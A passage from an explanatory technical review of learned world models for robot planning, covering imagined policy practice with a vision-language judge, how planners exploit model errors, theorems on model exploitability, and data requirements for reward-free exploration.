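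*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced RAW-Dream, a system that replaces the reward predictor with a text instruction and an off-the-shelf judge. The judge is Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that can answer questions about images and video. The policy also takes camera images and a text instruction, and outputs robot motions.

The world model is a video generator that the experimenters trained on attempts at 90 simulated tasks, successful and failed. They tested the system on 40 other tasks, in four suites that the world model had never trained on. Spatial has new arrangements, Object has new objects, Goal has new instructions and Long has long sequences of steps. The policy first learned from one demonstration per task and then practised in imagination:

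1. The policy acts inside the world model, which generates a video of the attempt.
2. The judge receives the video and the instruction and is asked five times whether the robot succeeded. At least four votes count as success.
3. The world model replays each successful attempt with the same actions but different random noise. If the judge now votes for failure, the system discards the attempt.
4. Training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely, relative to the other attempts in a group of eight.

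The third step targets successes that exist only in the generated video. It raised average success from 49.4% to 52.3%.

These are the success rates in the real simulator. The last column is for a policy that practised there, with correct rewards, for about 2,560 episodes:

| Suite | One demonstration per task | Imagination, no new data for the world model | Imagination, 10 demonstrations added | Imagination, 500 attempts added | Practice in the simulator |
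|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 54.6% | 65.8% | 73.2% | 82.0% | 68.8% |
| Object | 46.4% | 47.2% | 60.2% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Goal | 52.2% | 60.2% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 65.2% |
| Long | 20.2% | 35.8% | 36.6% | 38.6% | 22.4% |
| Average | 43.4% | 52.3% | 57.1% | 66.0% | 58.8% |

Without data from the new tasks, imagined practice raised average success by 8.9 percentage points. It barely helped on the Object suite, where the generated videos were least accurate. Adding data from those tasks to the world model's training set fixed this, which suggests that the world model had limited the gains.

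The Goal suite improved much less with better data, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judge. They tested it on about 10,000 recorded attempts per suite with known outcomes. On Goal, it recognized only 24.5% of the successful attempts, and 39% of the attempts it labeled successful had failed. A policy trained on these labels is not rewarded for most of its successes and is rewarded for some failures. The judge may not be the whole explanation, though, because practice in the simulator with correct rewards gained only 13.0 points on Goal, compared with 32.4 on Object.

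The method also worked on a real robot arm, using a world model trained on other robot datasets and about four hours of people moving objects around without a set task. After three demonstrations per task, practice inside the world model raised average success on four tasks from 50.0% to 71.7%.

### What the user can replace

These systems all allow a new goal without retraining the world model, but they differ in what the user has to supply:

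| What the user replaces | Examples | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| Goal image | V-JEPA 2-AC, RoboJEPA, DINO-WM, LeWM, JEPA-WM, Navigation World Models | A picture of the outcome |
| Hand-written cost | PLDM's reversed distance, route limits in Navigation World Models | A formula or rule over things the model predicts or the actions it takes |
| Learned reward predictor | Dreamer 4 | Labelled examples, then more policy training |
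| Text instruction with a judge | RAW-Dream | A sentence and a few demonstrations, then more policy training |

A goal image is the quickest to replace, since the planner can use a new one in its next search, but someone has to produce it. The experimenters made RoboJEPA's goal images by moving the arm through a set motion and placing the object in its gripper by hand, so the desired outcome had already happened once before the robot planned for it. A goal image also fixes details the user may not care about, such as where the arm ends up.

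Hand-written costs are rare in large models, since most of these predict unnamed features.

A learned reward predictor can make a policy worse when labels are scarce. Wang and colleagues trained one on the same ten demonstrations per suite as their policy. Practicing with the predictor's rewards lowered the policy's average success from 43.4% to 31.7%, whereas using the vision-language judge under the same conditions raised it to 49.4%. The predictor had learned what expert demonstrations look like and misjudged the messier attempts that the world model generated.

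Text is the easiest way to state a goal, but RAW-Dream needs practice before it can act on a new instruction. Practising for a suite of ten tasks took about two days on eight high-end graphics cards. Before the demonstrations, the policy's success rate on the new tasks was only 3.7%.

### Where the plans break down

Meta's *Introducing V-JEPA 2* describes the model as able to plan with "unfamiliar objects in new environments". The tests support this for a narrow range of goals. Robot arms reached positions and grasped, lifted, carried and placed objects. Simulated agents crossed rooms and mazes, pushed a block and gathered particles into a square. Nearly all of these goals are final arrangements to reach, and very few tests required the system to avoid something or keep a condition true along the way.

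The plans were also short. V-JEPA 2-AC planned one action ahead, and RoboJEPA planned five, or about a second of motion at its model's rate. Zhou and colleagues chose Push-T goals reachable within 25 steps. Longer searches are harder because prediction errors add up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. RAW-Dream's Long tasks average 472 steps, but a trained policy supplies the actions, so no planner has to search for them.

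Camera position can make V-JEPA 2-AC's plans fail, because the model has to infer from the image which way "left" or "forward" points for the arm, and the arm's base is often out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked for all their experiments. Their success rates therefore come from a favourable viewpoint, and results may be worse with the camera elsewhere, even with the same model and goal.

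Contact is hard to plan for because a camera shows little about how firmly a gripper holds an object. RoboJEPA models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) compared a planner using V-JEPA 2.1 features with one whose features were also trained on touch data, keeping the goal, search settings and controller the same. In 50 matched grasp-and-lift scenes, the video-only planner succeeded in 27 and the touch-trained one in 43. Better features alone therefore prevented many of the failures.

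DINO-WM handled new layouts better than new objects. It succeeded in 82% of trials when Zhou and colleagues moved the wall and the door to places absent from the training data. Success fell to 34% when they replaced the Push-T block with shapes absent from training. The encoder was trained on a huge variety of images, but the predictor was trained on pushes of only four shapes, and a block's shape affects how it turns when pushed.

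## Why does a planner find its model's mistakes?

A planner finds its model's mistakes because it ranks plans by predicted return, and a plan can rank high either because it is good or because the model overrates it. For any plan,

predicted return = true return + model error

so a search for the highest predicted return favours high true returns and large positive errors alike. Negative errors usually do less harm, since the planner passes over a plan that the model underrates and takes another one.

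This happens even if the model is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect in decision analysis, where people rank alternatives by estimated value. Its simplest example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three alternatives, each truly worth 0. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it gets, on average, 0.85 less than estimated.

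*SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for autonomous cars, applies the curse to planners and adds that the loss depends on the errors at only two plans. Call the truly best plan b and the chosen plan c. The planner chose c, so true(c) + error(c) is at least true(b) + error(b). Rearranged, this gives

true(b) − true(c) ≤ error(c) − error(b)

Even if the model is accurate on every other plan, this loss is no smaller. A large positive error makes a plan more likely to be chosen, so c is more likely than a random plan to have one.

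### One unfamiliar plan in a thousand

Suppose the model correctly predicts a score of 10 for the best familiar plan. One candidate plan in 1,000 is unfamiliar, meaning it leads to states the training data did not cover. Each unfamiliar plan has a true score of 0, but the model's error on it is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

A normal error exceeds one standard deviation 15.9% of the time. Each candidate therefore has a chance of 0.001 × 0.159 = 0.000159 of being unfamiliar and scoring above 10. The chance that at least one of N candidates does so, and that the planner picks a worthless plan, is

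1 − (1 − 0.000159)ᴺ

which is 1.6% for 100 candidates and 80% for 10,000. PlaNet scores 10,000 plans for each decision.

With a new reward, the best familiar plan might score only 3, perhaps because the data came from a robot doing a different task. An unfamiliar plan then wins if the model overestimates its score by more than 0.3 standard deviations, which happens 38% of the time.

| Score of the best familiar plan | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
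|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 80% |
| 3 | 4% | 98% |

The new reward has only narrowed the gap between the best familiar plan and the worthless ones; the model has not changed. The same thing happens in decision analysis, where Smith and Winkler (2007) report in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the alternatives move apart.

These figures depend on several assumptions. If the errors had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, the 80% would fall to about 20%. The example also assumes that the errors are independent. If the model made one shared error on all unfamiliar plans, 10,000 candidates would raise the chance to only 16%, because the planner would get one draw from the bell curve instead of about ten. Finally, the example keeps the best familiar score fixed, although a larger search would also find better familiar plans,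 and it treats every unfamiliar plan as worthless, although some might be excellent.

Finally, it assumes that the planner draws all its candidates at once. CEM draws each new round near the winners of the last one, so a single overrated plan can pull the rest of the search toward it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, prove similar results for a fixed set of candidates, so they treat them as predictions about CEM, not guarantees. They assume that the candidates are about equally good and that their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The winner is then overrated by about σ√(2 ln N), or 3.0σ for 100 candidates and 4.3σ for 10,000. This error grows slowly, whereas the jump from 1.6% to 80% occurs because a sample of 100 usually contains no unfamiliar plan.

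### Overrated plans in a robot simulator

Jia and colleagues also looked for the effect in DINO-WM, which plans by minimizing the distance to a goal image. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they calculated this distance twice for each executed plan, once from the predicted outcome and once from the real one. They then measured how well each distance separated successes from failures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The distance scored 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predicted ones, so it was a good measure of success here but nearly useless when calculated from the model's predictions.

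Each task also had a recorded solution with a true cost of 0. The model predicted a cost of about 0.58 for these solutions and about 0.32 for CEM's choices, so it rated plans that failed as better than plans that worked. CEM's lowest-cost plan failed on 68 of 112 tasks. In these failures the real cost was always higher than the predicted cost, typically 2.3 times as high.

But planning can also fail because the search misses a good plan. On Push-T, the block-pushing task, DINO-WM failed in 34 of 96 test episodes. In 29 of those, the model correctly ranked the recorded solution above every plan CEM had tried, so the planner would have chosen that solution if CEM had found it.

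### From one wrong step to a wrong return

The telescoping lemma splits a plan's error into the errors the model makes at each step. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2018) derived a version of the lemma, which *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) adapted.

Let f be the model and T the true transition function, and assume for simplicity that neither involves chance. Let s₀, s₁, … be the states that the plan visits inside the model. Let Vₖ(s) be the reward the robot would truly collect from state s onward, counting s itself, if it were in s after k moves and carried out the rest of the plan. This is the exact value, not a learned estimate. For a plan of n moves without a discount,

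predicted return − true return = sum over k from 0 to n − 1 of [ Vₖ₊₁(f(sₖ, aₖ)) − Vₖ₊₁(T(sₖ, aₖ)) ]

The gap between a plan's predicted and true return is a sum of differences, one for each state the plan visits inside the model. Each difference is how much more the model's predicted next state is worth, given the rest of the plan, than the next state the world would really produce from the same state.

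Suppose the first k moves are carried out in the model and the rest in the real world. With k = 0 this gives the true return, and with k = n the predicted one. Raising k by one moves a single step from the world into the model, which changes the return by exactly one term of the sum. When these changes are added up, the returns in between cancel, leaving the predicted return minus the true one.

The two-room robot's model might wrongly predict that the robot can pass through the wall. The goal is again the middle of the far room, at (4, 2). The plan "3 east, then 1 east and 2 north" has predicted positions (3, 0) and (4, 2) and a predicted return of −3 + 0 = −3. The best plan through the door in the original example has a return of −4, so the planner picks this plan instead. The robot actually stops at the wall, at (2, 0), and stays there, which earns −4 − 4 = −8.

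The first step accounts for the whole gap. If the robot really were at (3, 0), its second move would take it to the goal, so that state is worth −3. The state it actually reaches is worth −8, which is 5 less. The second prediction is correct and adds no error, so the model overrates the plan by 5.

Suppose the same model is used with the chaser reward, which is the distance from a chaser at (4, 0). The same plan now has a predicted return of 1 + 2 = 3 and a true return of 2 + 2 = 4, so the prediction is too low. The error that ruins the first goal makes no difference to this one, because going north and then west has a return of 13, and the planner would choose that even if it predicted the other plan's return correctly.

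The reward affects which errors matter because it determines how much a wrong next state changes a plan's score, and also which plans score well and therefore which states the chosen plan visits. Luo and colleagues describe their bound as measuring the difference between model and world "with respect to the particular reward function". By contrast, the squared error used in training penalizes a one-metre mistake equally whether or not it puts the robot on the wrong side of a wall.

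However, Yu and colleagues point out that the gap depends on the true values, which are unknown, so nobody can calculate it before acting. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a mirrored form of the lemma that takes the values from the model, but it requires the states visited in the real environment, so the plan has to be carried out first.

The lemma also suggests why long plans are riskier. A mistake can change every reward after it, and a longer plan has both more mistakes and more rewards after each one. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on the return error that grows with the square of the horizon, provided errors neither grow nor fade from step to step. Planning ten times as far ahead then raises the limit a hundredfold. Errors in a learned reward predictor add up only in proportion to the horizon.

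### The monsters that never fired

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They trained an agent for a level of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs. The reward was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100. They trained a world model on 10,000 episodes of random play to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained a tiny controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside that model.

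In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither tactic worked in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their controller could also read the model's internal state, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the simulation.

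The controller was a policy, but it was chosen the way a planner chooses a plan. An evolutionary algorithm tried many controllers and kept those that the model predicted would survive longest.

To make cheating harder, the experimenters added randomness to the model's predictions, using a temperature setting. They trained a controller at each temperature and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
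|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survived 210 steps. The striking failure in the top row is a poor example of a search finding a model's mistakes. At that temperature, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so almost any controller would have had a near-perfect score. The vanishing fireballs are a better example, because the model produced fireballs in that case and the controller had to find the movements that stopped them.

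### Accurate models that control badly

If a planner's choice depends on a few errors, a model's average accuracy may be a poor predictor of how well it controls anything. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They started from a model of the cart and pole that earned a reward of 176 with a CEM planner. They then adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to minimize the planner's reward, with a heavy penalty for reducing the likelihood the model assigned to the next states in held-out recordings.

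The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. The two models led to similar plans except around one moment, when a small change in the predictions altered the outcome. Lambert and colleagues call the underlying problem objective mismatch, meaning that training optimizes prediction accuracy while the planner optimizes reward.

This proves that a model can control badly even if it predicts well, but the experimenters had to search for such a model. They also compared likelihood and reward across 1,000 ordinary cart-pole models and 2,400 models of a simulated cheetah. Models with higher likelihood on recordings of expert behaviour tended to yield more reward, but there was no clear trend for likelihood on data spread over the whole space of states and actions.

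Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, found the same mismatch in recent models that had not been built to show it. They gave DINO-WM and LeWM further training, in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. They fixed 128 candidate plans for each starting state and executed them all in the simulator, so that they could assess the model's choices separately from the planner's search. Prediction error fell in all 18 combinations, but the choice of plan improved significantly in only 7. Error fell by the same 23% in one combination on Push-T and another on a cube-moving task. This closed half the gap on Push-T between the model's choices and those it would have made with the true outcomes, but did not detectably change the choices on the cube task.

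Much of a model's error is the same for every candidate plan. If the model adds 5 to the cost of every plan, their ranking doesn't change, so the planner makes the same choice. In these models, between 35% and 83% of the variance in the cost error was constant in this way. Lu and colleagues isolated the part of the error that can reorder plans. The amount by which training reduced that part had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for ordinary prediction error. A correlation of 0.61 is still substantial, so average error has some value as a guide. This fits with RoboJEPA, whose larger models predicted better and reached more goals.

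### A planner with little to exploit

Some planners show hardly any exploitation. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which an agent swings up a two-link pendulum. They found only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest this is because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

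The first reason fits the telescoping lemma, though the horizon was not tiny. The measurement was made on a version of Dream-MPC built on the Dreamer agent, which plans 15 steps ahead, three more than PlaNet. A bigger difference is that this planner searches much less. A learned policy proposes five plans, and the planner improves each with one gradient step, a small change to the actions in the direction that raises predicted return fastest. This takes 75 model predictions per decision, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet. In the terms of the worked example, Dream-MPC draws five candidates, all close to familiar behaviour.

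Taking only one gradient step may also help. *CriticJEPA* (2026) shows that each step is the sum of two parts, one that improves the true outcome and one that increases the model's overestimate. Gradients are not necessarily worse than sampling, though. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on the same models and found that predicted returns exceeded actual returns by about 2 for all of them. The likely source was a value function deliberately trained to be optimistic, so a gap between predicted and actual returns does not by itself prove that the search caused it.

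Replanning corrects for a slipping wheel but not for every error. The robot whose model wrongly includes a hole in the wall will observe that it is at the wall, predict again that it can pass through, and keep pushing. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports a related problem with rewards learned from human preferences. On some tasks, the planner kept pursuing plans that looked good when it made them but not when it replanned.

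Acrobot Swingup was also a favourable test because the model, the policy and the value function had all been trained on the reward the planner was using. After a reward swap, the old policy would propose plans for the old goal. Without that policy, the planner would need to search much more widely to find good plans, and would also come across more of the plans that the model overrates.

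## Can an imperfect model be safe for every reward?

In the strictest sense, an imperfect model cannot be safe for every reward, except in special cases where its errors cancel out. It can be approximately safe for every reward if it is accurate everywhere and the planner does not look too far ahead, or if its training data are thorough enough. Most proofs concern environments with finitely many states and actions, where theorists can work out how much accuracy or data a guarantee requires.

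*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines safety by the order in which a model places policies. Let J(π) be the true expected return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its predicted return. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′)

If plans count as policies, the two-room model with a hole in the wall has this fault, because it ranks the plan through the wall above the better plan through the door.

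Only the order in which the model ranks policies matters. A model that overrates every policy equally is therefore safe, but an almost perfect model may still reverse two policies of nearly equal value. The definition is based on one for reward hacking, and the paper shows how to turn any case of exploitation into a case of reward hacking.

### Why almost every model reverses something

Two rankings can differ without reversing anything, since one may have a tie where the other has a winner. A model whose only fault was a few such ties would be imperfect but safe. The paper proves that no such model exists when the set of policies is large enough. A model is exploitable whenever these conditions hold:

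- The policies do not all have the same true return, and they do not all have the same predicted return. The paper calls this non-trivial.
- The predicted returns do not put the policies in exactly the true order. The paper calls this non-equivalent.
- The set of policies contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every policy that results from slightly changing its action probabilities.

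The set of all policies that choose actions based on the current state contains an open subset, and so does the set of policies within some margin of the best return. An engineer therefore cannot avoid reversals by considering only good policies.

The reason is geometric. A policy is a list of action probabilities, so it is a point in a space with one dimension for each probability that can vary freely. The true return and the predicted return can be pictured as two heights above each point, which form two landscapes over the same space. Each landscape's gradient at a point is the direction in which it rises fastest.

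Suppose the true return rises fastest when the first probability increases, and the predicted return rises fastest when the second increases. Increasing the first probability while decreasing the second then raises the true return and lowers the predicted one. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. Such a direction exists whenever the gradients of the true and predicted returns point in different directions.

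A model could avoid exploitation only if both gradients pointed the same way at every policy in the open subset. The return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, because the state values solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients contain those probabilities. For functions of this kind, gradients that point the same way throughout a small region do so everywhere. The model would then rank all policies correctly, which the second condition rules out.

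The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but the planner may never choose between those two policies, and the policy with the highest predicted return may still be the best one. A reversal also counts even if the returns differ by only a billionth. If both policies are within 0.1 of the best true return, choosing the worse one lowers the true return by at most 0.1.

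The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions, so it does not directly cover a robot arm with continuous positions. It does not apply to a short list of policies either. The paper gives an example with two states, either of which may be the starting state, and a reward of 1 for taking the right action in each. One policy always takes the right action, one never does, and one does so in only one of the states. Whatever transitions the model predicts, their returns are the maximum, zero and something in between, so every model ranks the three correctly. The paper leaves open which finite sets of policies are safe in general.

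### The same model under two rewards

A two-state environment from the paper's proofs shows how exploitability depends on the reward. It can be pictured as a robot standing on a charger, with a red and a blue button. Pressing red keeps the robot on the charger, while each press of blue has a 1% chance of knocking it off permanently. The learned model swaps the two buttons' effects. The discount factor is 10/11, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 11.

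First, suppose the reward is 1 for each press of the red button. The true and predicted returns are both 11 for always pressing red and both 0 for always pressing blue. The model is wrong about the charger, but the charger does not affect this reward.

Now change the reward to 1 for each step spent on the charger:

| Policy | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Always press red | 11 | 10 |
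| Always press blue | 10 | 11 |

The model is now exploitable, although nobody has changed it.

A reward that depends only on the action is not enough to make a model safe, however, because the policies must also ignore the state. Under the earlier reward for pressing red, a policy that presses red on the charger and blue off it stays on the charger in reality and earns 11. The model predicts that it will eventually fall off and stop pressing red, for a return of 10. A policy that presses red 95% of the time in any state has a return of 10.45 both in reality and in the model. The model therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

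When both the reward and every policy ignore the state, all transition models rank the policies the same way. The same is true when the discount is 0 and only the immediate reward counts. Neither exception helps much in practice, because a planner that replans after every observation chooses different actions in different states, and the reason for having a world model is to look more than one step ahead.

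The geometry of the gradients also gives an answer for all rewards at once. A policy's return is the sum, over states and actions, of the reward times the policy's discounted visit count. For any two policies, the differences between their visit counts form one list in the world and another in the model. If the two lists are not proportional, some reward makes the first policy better in reality and worse in the model. The lists can be proportional for every pair of policies only if the model gets every policy's visit counts right. So if policies can reach every state and the model gets any visit counts wrong, some reward makes the model exploitable.

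### How far ahead is safe?

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies where one is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model.

The model's error δ is the largest total variation distance between its predictions and the true dynamics, over all states and actions. For a given state and action, this distance is the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any set of next states. In the charger example, δ is 0.01 because the model is wrong by one percentage point about each button.

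For rewards between 0 and 1, the model is not ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. With an error of 0.0001, it is (2 + √40,000)/2 = 101 steps. Making the safe horizon roughly ten times longer therefore requires reducing the model's error by a factor of 100.

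The proof starts from the simulation lemma, a known result that bounds the difference between any policy's predicted and true returns, given δ and the horizon. In a reversal of more than ε in both directions, the errors on the two policies must total more than 2ε, so at least one must exceed ε. If the lemma rules out an error that large, it also rules out the reversal. Under the same bound, a planner that picks the policy with the highest predicted return loses at most 2ε compared with the best policy.

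No better formula based on ε and δ alone is possible. The charger example has an effective horizon of 11 and an error of 0.01, and its reversal is exactly 1. With any longer horizon, the reversal would exceed the tolerance. But for most models, the largest reversal is smaller than the formula allows. The paper compares the formula with pairs of three-state models at an effective horizon of 10. In one pair, the formula could rule out only reversals above 8.79, while the largest actual reversal was 0.66. In another, the formula's limit was 8.52 and the largest actual reversal was 4.35.

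The reward does not appear in the formula, so the guarantee holds for any new reward between 0 and 1. The difficulty is that δ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those without data. If the two-room robot has never visited the south-west corner, nothing limits the model's error there. δ could then be as high as 1, and the safe horizon with a tolerance of 1 would be only two steps.

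Total variation distance also doesn't account for how far apart two states are. Suppose the room is divided into small squares and the model predicts a single next state. If that prediction is one square away from where the robot really ends up, the model gives the true outcome a probability of zero, so δ is 1, the same as if it had put the robot in the wrong room. The formula guarantees almost nothing for a model like this, even if plans made with it work well.

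### Exploring without a reward

A model need not be accurate in states that the robot is very unlikely to reach, whatever policy it follows. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to work out how much data would make a model good enough for any reward. In the paper's setting, an agent first explores for a number of episodes, each H steps long, without receiving a reward. Someone then chooses a reward, possibly to make the agent fail. The agent must find a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible without collecting more data.

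Their method has four steps:

1. For each state and each time step, the agent gets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and learns policies that get it there.
2. It runs a random mixture of these policies and records the transitions.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting.
4. When the real reward arrives, any standard planning algorithm finds a policy using those estimates.

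The exploration is free of task rewards, but it still uses rewards of its own, one for each state and time step.

The method ignores states that every policy is very unlikely to reach. With 100 states, episodes of 10 steps and ε = 1, the cut-off is a probability of 1 in 20,000. Each state-action pair in the remaining states must appear in the data at least 1/(2SAH) as often as it would under the policy that visits it most, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode.

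Jin and colleagues prove that with enough such data, every policy's predicted return is within ε of its true return, for every reward at the same time. This removes most of the optimizer's curse, because no policy's predicted return can be more than ε too high, no matter how many policies a planner compares.

Their method needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as ε shrinks. They also proved that any method needs at least about H²S²A/ε². Later work lowered the first figure to H⁴S²A/ε² and then to H³S²A/ε². Ridel and Cohen (2026) closed the remaining gap in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* by proving that H³S²A/ε² is also the minimum when transition probabilities can change from one time step to the next. In such an environment, an agent might wait before acting, so it has to learn what would happen at each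 possible time.

This is how the cost compares with learning for a single known reward:

| What the data must support | Episodes needed, leaving out constants, logarithms and lesser terms |
|---|---|
| One known reward | H³SA/ε² |
| Any reward from a limited list | H³SA/ε² |
| Any reward at all | H³S²A/ε² |

Supporting every reward takes about S times as many episodes as supporting one, where S is the number of states. In an environment with 100 states, it takes about 100 times as many.

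The extra factor arises because an agent that knows the reward has less to learn. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms at random. If the agent knows the reward, it only has to estimate the action's average reward, and the error after n tries shrinks like 1/√n however many rooms there are. To be ready for any reward, it has to estimate the probability of every room, because someone could put the reward in exactly those rooms whose probabilities the model overestimates, and the small errors would then add up instead of cancelling. The combined error shrinks like √(100/n), so the same accuracy takes 100 times as many tries. Jin and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove their minimum.

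Most engineers do not need a model that works for every possible reward. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that preparing for a limited list of rewards takes about as much exploration as preparing for a single one, even though the agent sees no rewards while exploring. If the list is chosen independently of the model's errors, it is unlikely to include a reward that leads the planner to exploit them.

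This saving is proved only for very high accuracy, because the 2023 method needs a further H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε episodes, which outweighs the figure in the table unless ε is extremely small. Ridel and Cohen reduced this extra term to H⁴S²A/ε, but with 100 states and 10 steps it still dominates unless ε is below about 0.001.

### Covering one good policy or all of them

Many planners never get to choose their data. Their models come from offline learning, which uses a fixed set of recordings, and the question becomes whether those recordings cover what a new reward requires. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, review the theory. They measure coverage by comparing how often a policy visits each combination of state and action with how often the data contain it. The largest of these ratios is the policy's concentrability coefficient, C:

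C(π) = largest value over all s and a of (share of π's visits at s, a) / (share of the data at s, a)

For example, if a policy spends 20% of its time in the doorway and the doorway makes up 1% of the data, C is at least 20. If the policy goes somewhere the data doesn't cover, C is infinite. The bound on the error in the policy's estimated return grows with √(C/n), where n is the amount of data. A policy with C = 20 therefore needs 20 times as much data as one with C = 1 for the same guarantee.

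A planner that picks the policy with the highest predicted return needs data that cover all policies, because it may overestimate the return of a poorly covered one and pick it. Such coverage can be impossible. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree-shaped environment, where every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 paths. However the data are spread, at least one path gets no more than 1/1,048,576 of the data, so its C is at least 1,048,576.

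Covering one good policy is much easier, and it is enough if the learner is cautious about what it does not know. Suppose a familiar option has an estimated reward of 8, give or take 1, and an unfamiliar one has an estimated reward of 10, give or take 6. A learner that compares the estimates picks the unfamiliar option, while a cautious learner compares the lowest plausible values, 7 and 4, and picks the familiar one. If the ranges are right, the cautious learner loses at most the difference between the best option's true reward and that same option's lowest plausible value, so it does not need data on bad options.

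Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, base their theory on the coefficient of the best policy alone. It equals 1 when the data come from an expert who follows that policy, and rises as other behaviour makes up more of the data. With nearly expert data, a cautious learner's loss also shrinks faster, like 1/N in the number of samples N instead of the usual 1/√N, so cutting the loss to a tenth takes ten times the data rather than a hundred times.

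But data that cover a good policy for one reward may not cover one for another, because the reward determines which policies are good. In the two-room example, a thousand trips through the door give a C close to 1 for reaching the far room, but C is infinite for avoiding the chaser if the best policy heads for a corner that the robot never visited. Data that cover all policies still do so after any reward swap, because this coverage does not depend on the reward.

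Even then, preparing for every reward takes more data than preparing for one. In *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yin and Wang (2021) studied planners that count transitions in a fixed dataset, and required the data to include every state that some policy can reach. A single reward takes about H²/(dε²) episodes, where d is the share of the data from the rarest recorded state-action pair. Supporting every reward takes S times as many, the same factor as with active exploration. For a list of K rewards, the number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of K, so going from 10 rewards to 1,000 roughly triples it.

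The factor of S comes from treating each state as unrelated to the others. Large world models instead apply what they learn from one image to similar ones. Theorists often study this kind of generalization in linear environments, where the transition probabilities are a linear function of d known features (a different d from Yin and Wang's). For these environments, *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reports the result stated in its title. According to Jiang and Xie, for any set of policies in such an environment, some data distribution keeps C at or below A × d for all of them, regardless of the number of states.

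A looser measure of coverage requires the data to include only the combinations of features that a policy encounters, not the exact states. This measure can be finite even when C is infinite, so an infinite C means only that this particular guarantee is missing. The new plan may still work. HILP, for example, reached the other room even though its training data contained no trips through the door. Whether a gap in the data matters depends partly on the features a model has learned, so an engineer cannot determine whether it matters by inspecting the dataset.

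## Does a new reward push the planner to where its model is wrong?

A new reward can in principle push the planner to where its model is wrong, but no published experiment seems to have isolated the effect. The best-known evidence comes from studies that recorded a simulated robot pursuing one goal, replaced the rewards in the recordings, and trained model-based methods on the altered recordings. Some methods failed badly. World-model errors could explain the failures, but so could a fault in how the methods learn values, which occurs even with a perfect model.

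### A jumping cheetah and a turning ant

Yu and colleagues built two such tests for their 2020 method MOPO. They first had an agent learn to run forward for a million steps and kept everything it did, from early stumbles to skilled running. One body was the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner that earned this reward at each step:

min(v, 3) − 0.1‖a‖²

Here v is forward speed and a is the list of motor commands, so the second term penalizes effort. (The paper prints "max" where this formula has "min", but its text describes a cap on speed.) They then relabelled the recordings with a reward for jumping while running:

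min(v, 3) − 0.1‖a‖² + 15(z − z₀)

z is the body's height and z₀ its height at the start. Rising by 0.2 metres now earns as much as running at the capped speed.

The other body was a four-legged ant. Its old reward was its forward speed vₓ minus a cost for effort. The new one rewards running at a 30-degree angle, with v_y as the sideways speed:

vₓ cos 30° + v_y sin 30° − effort cost

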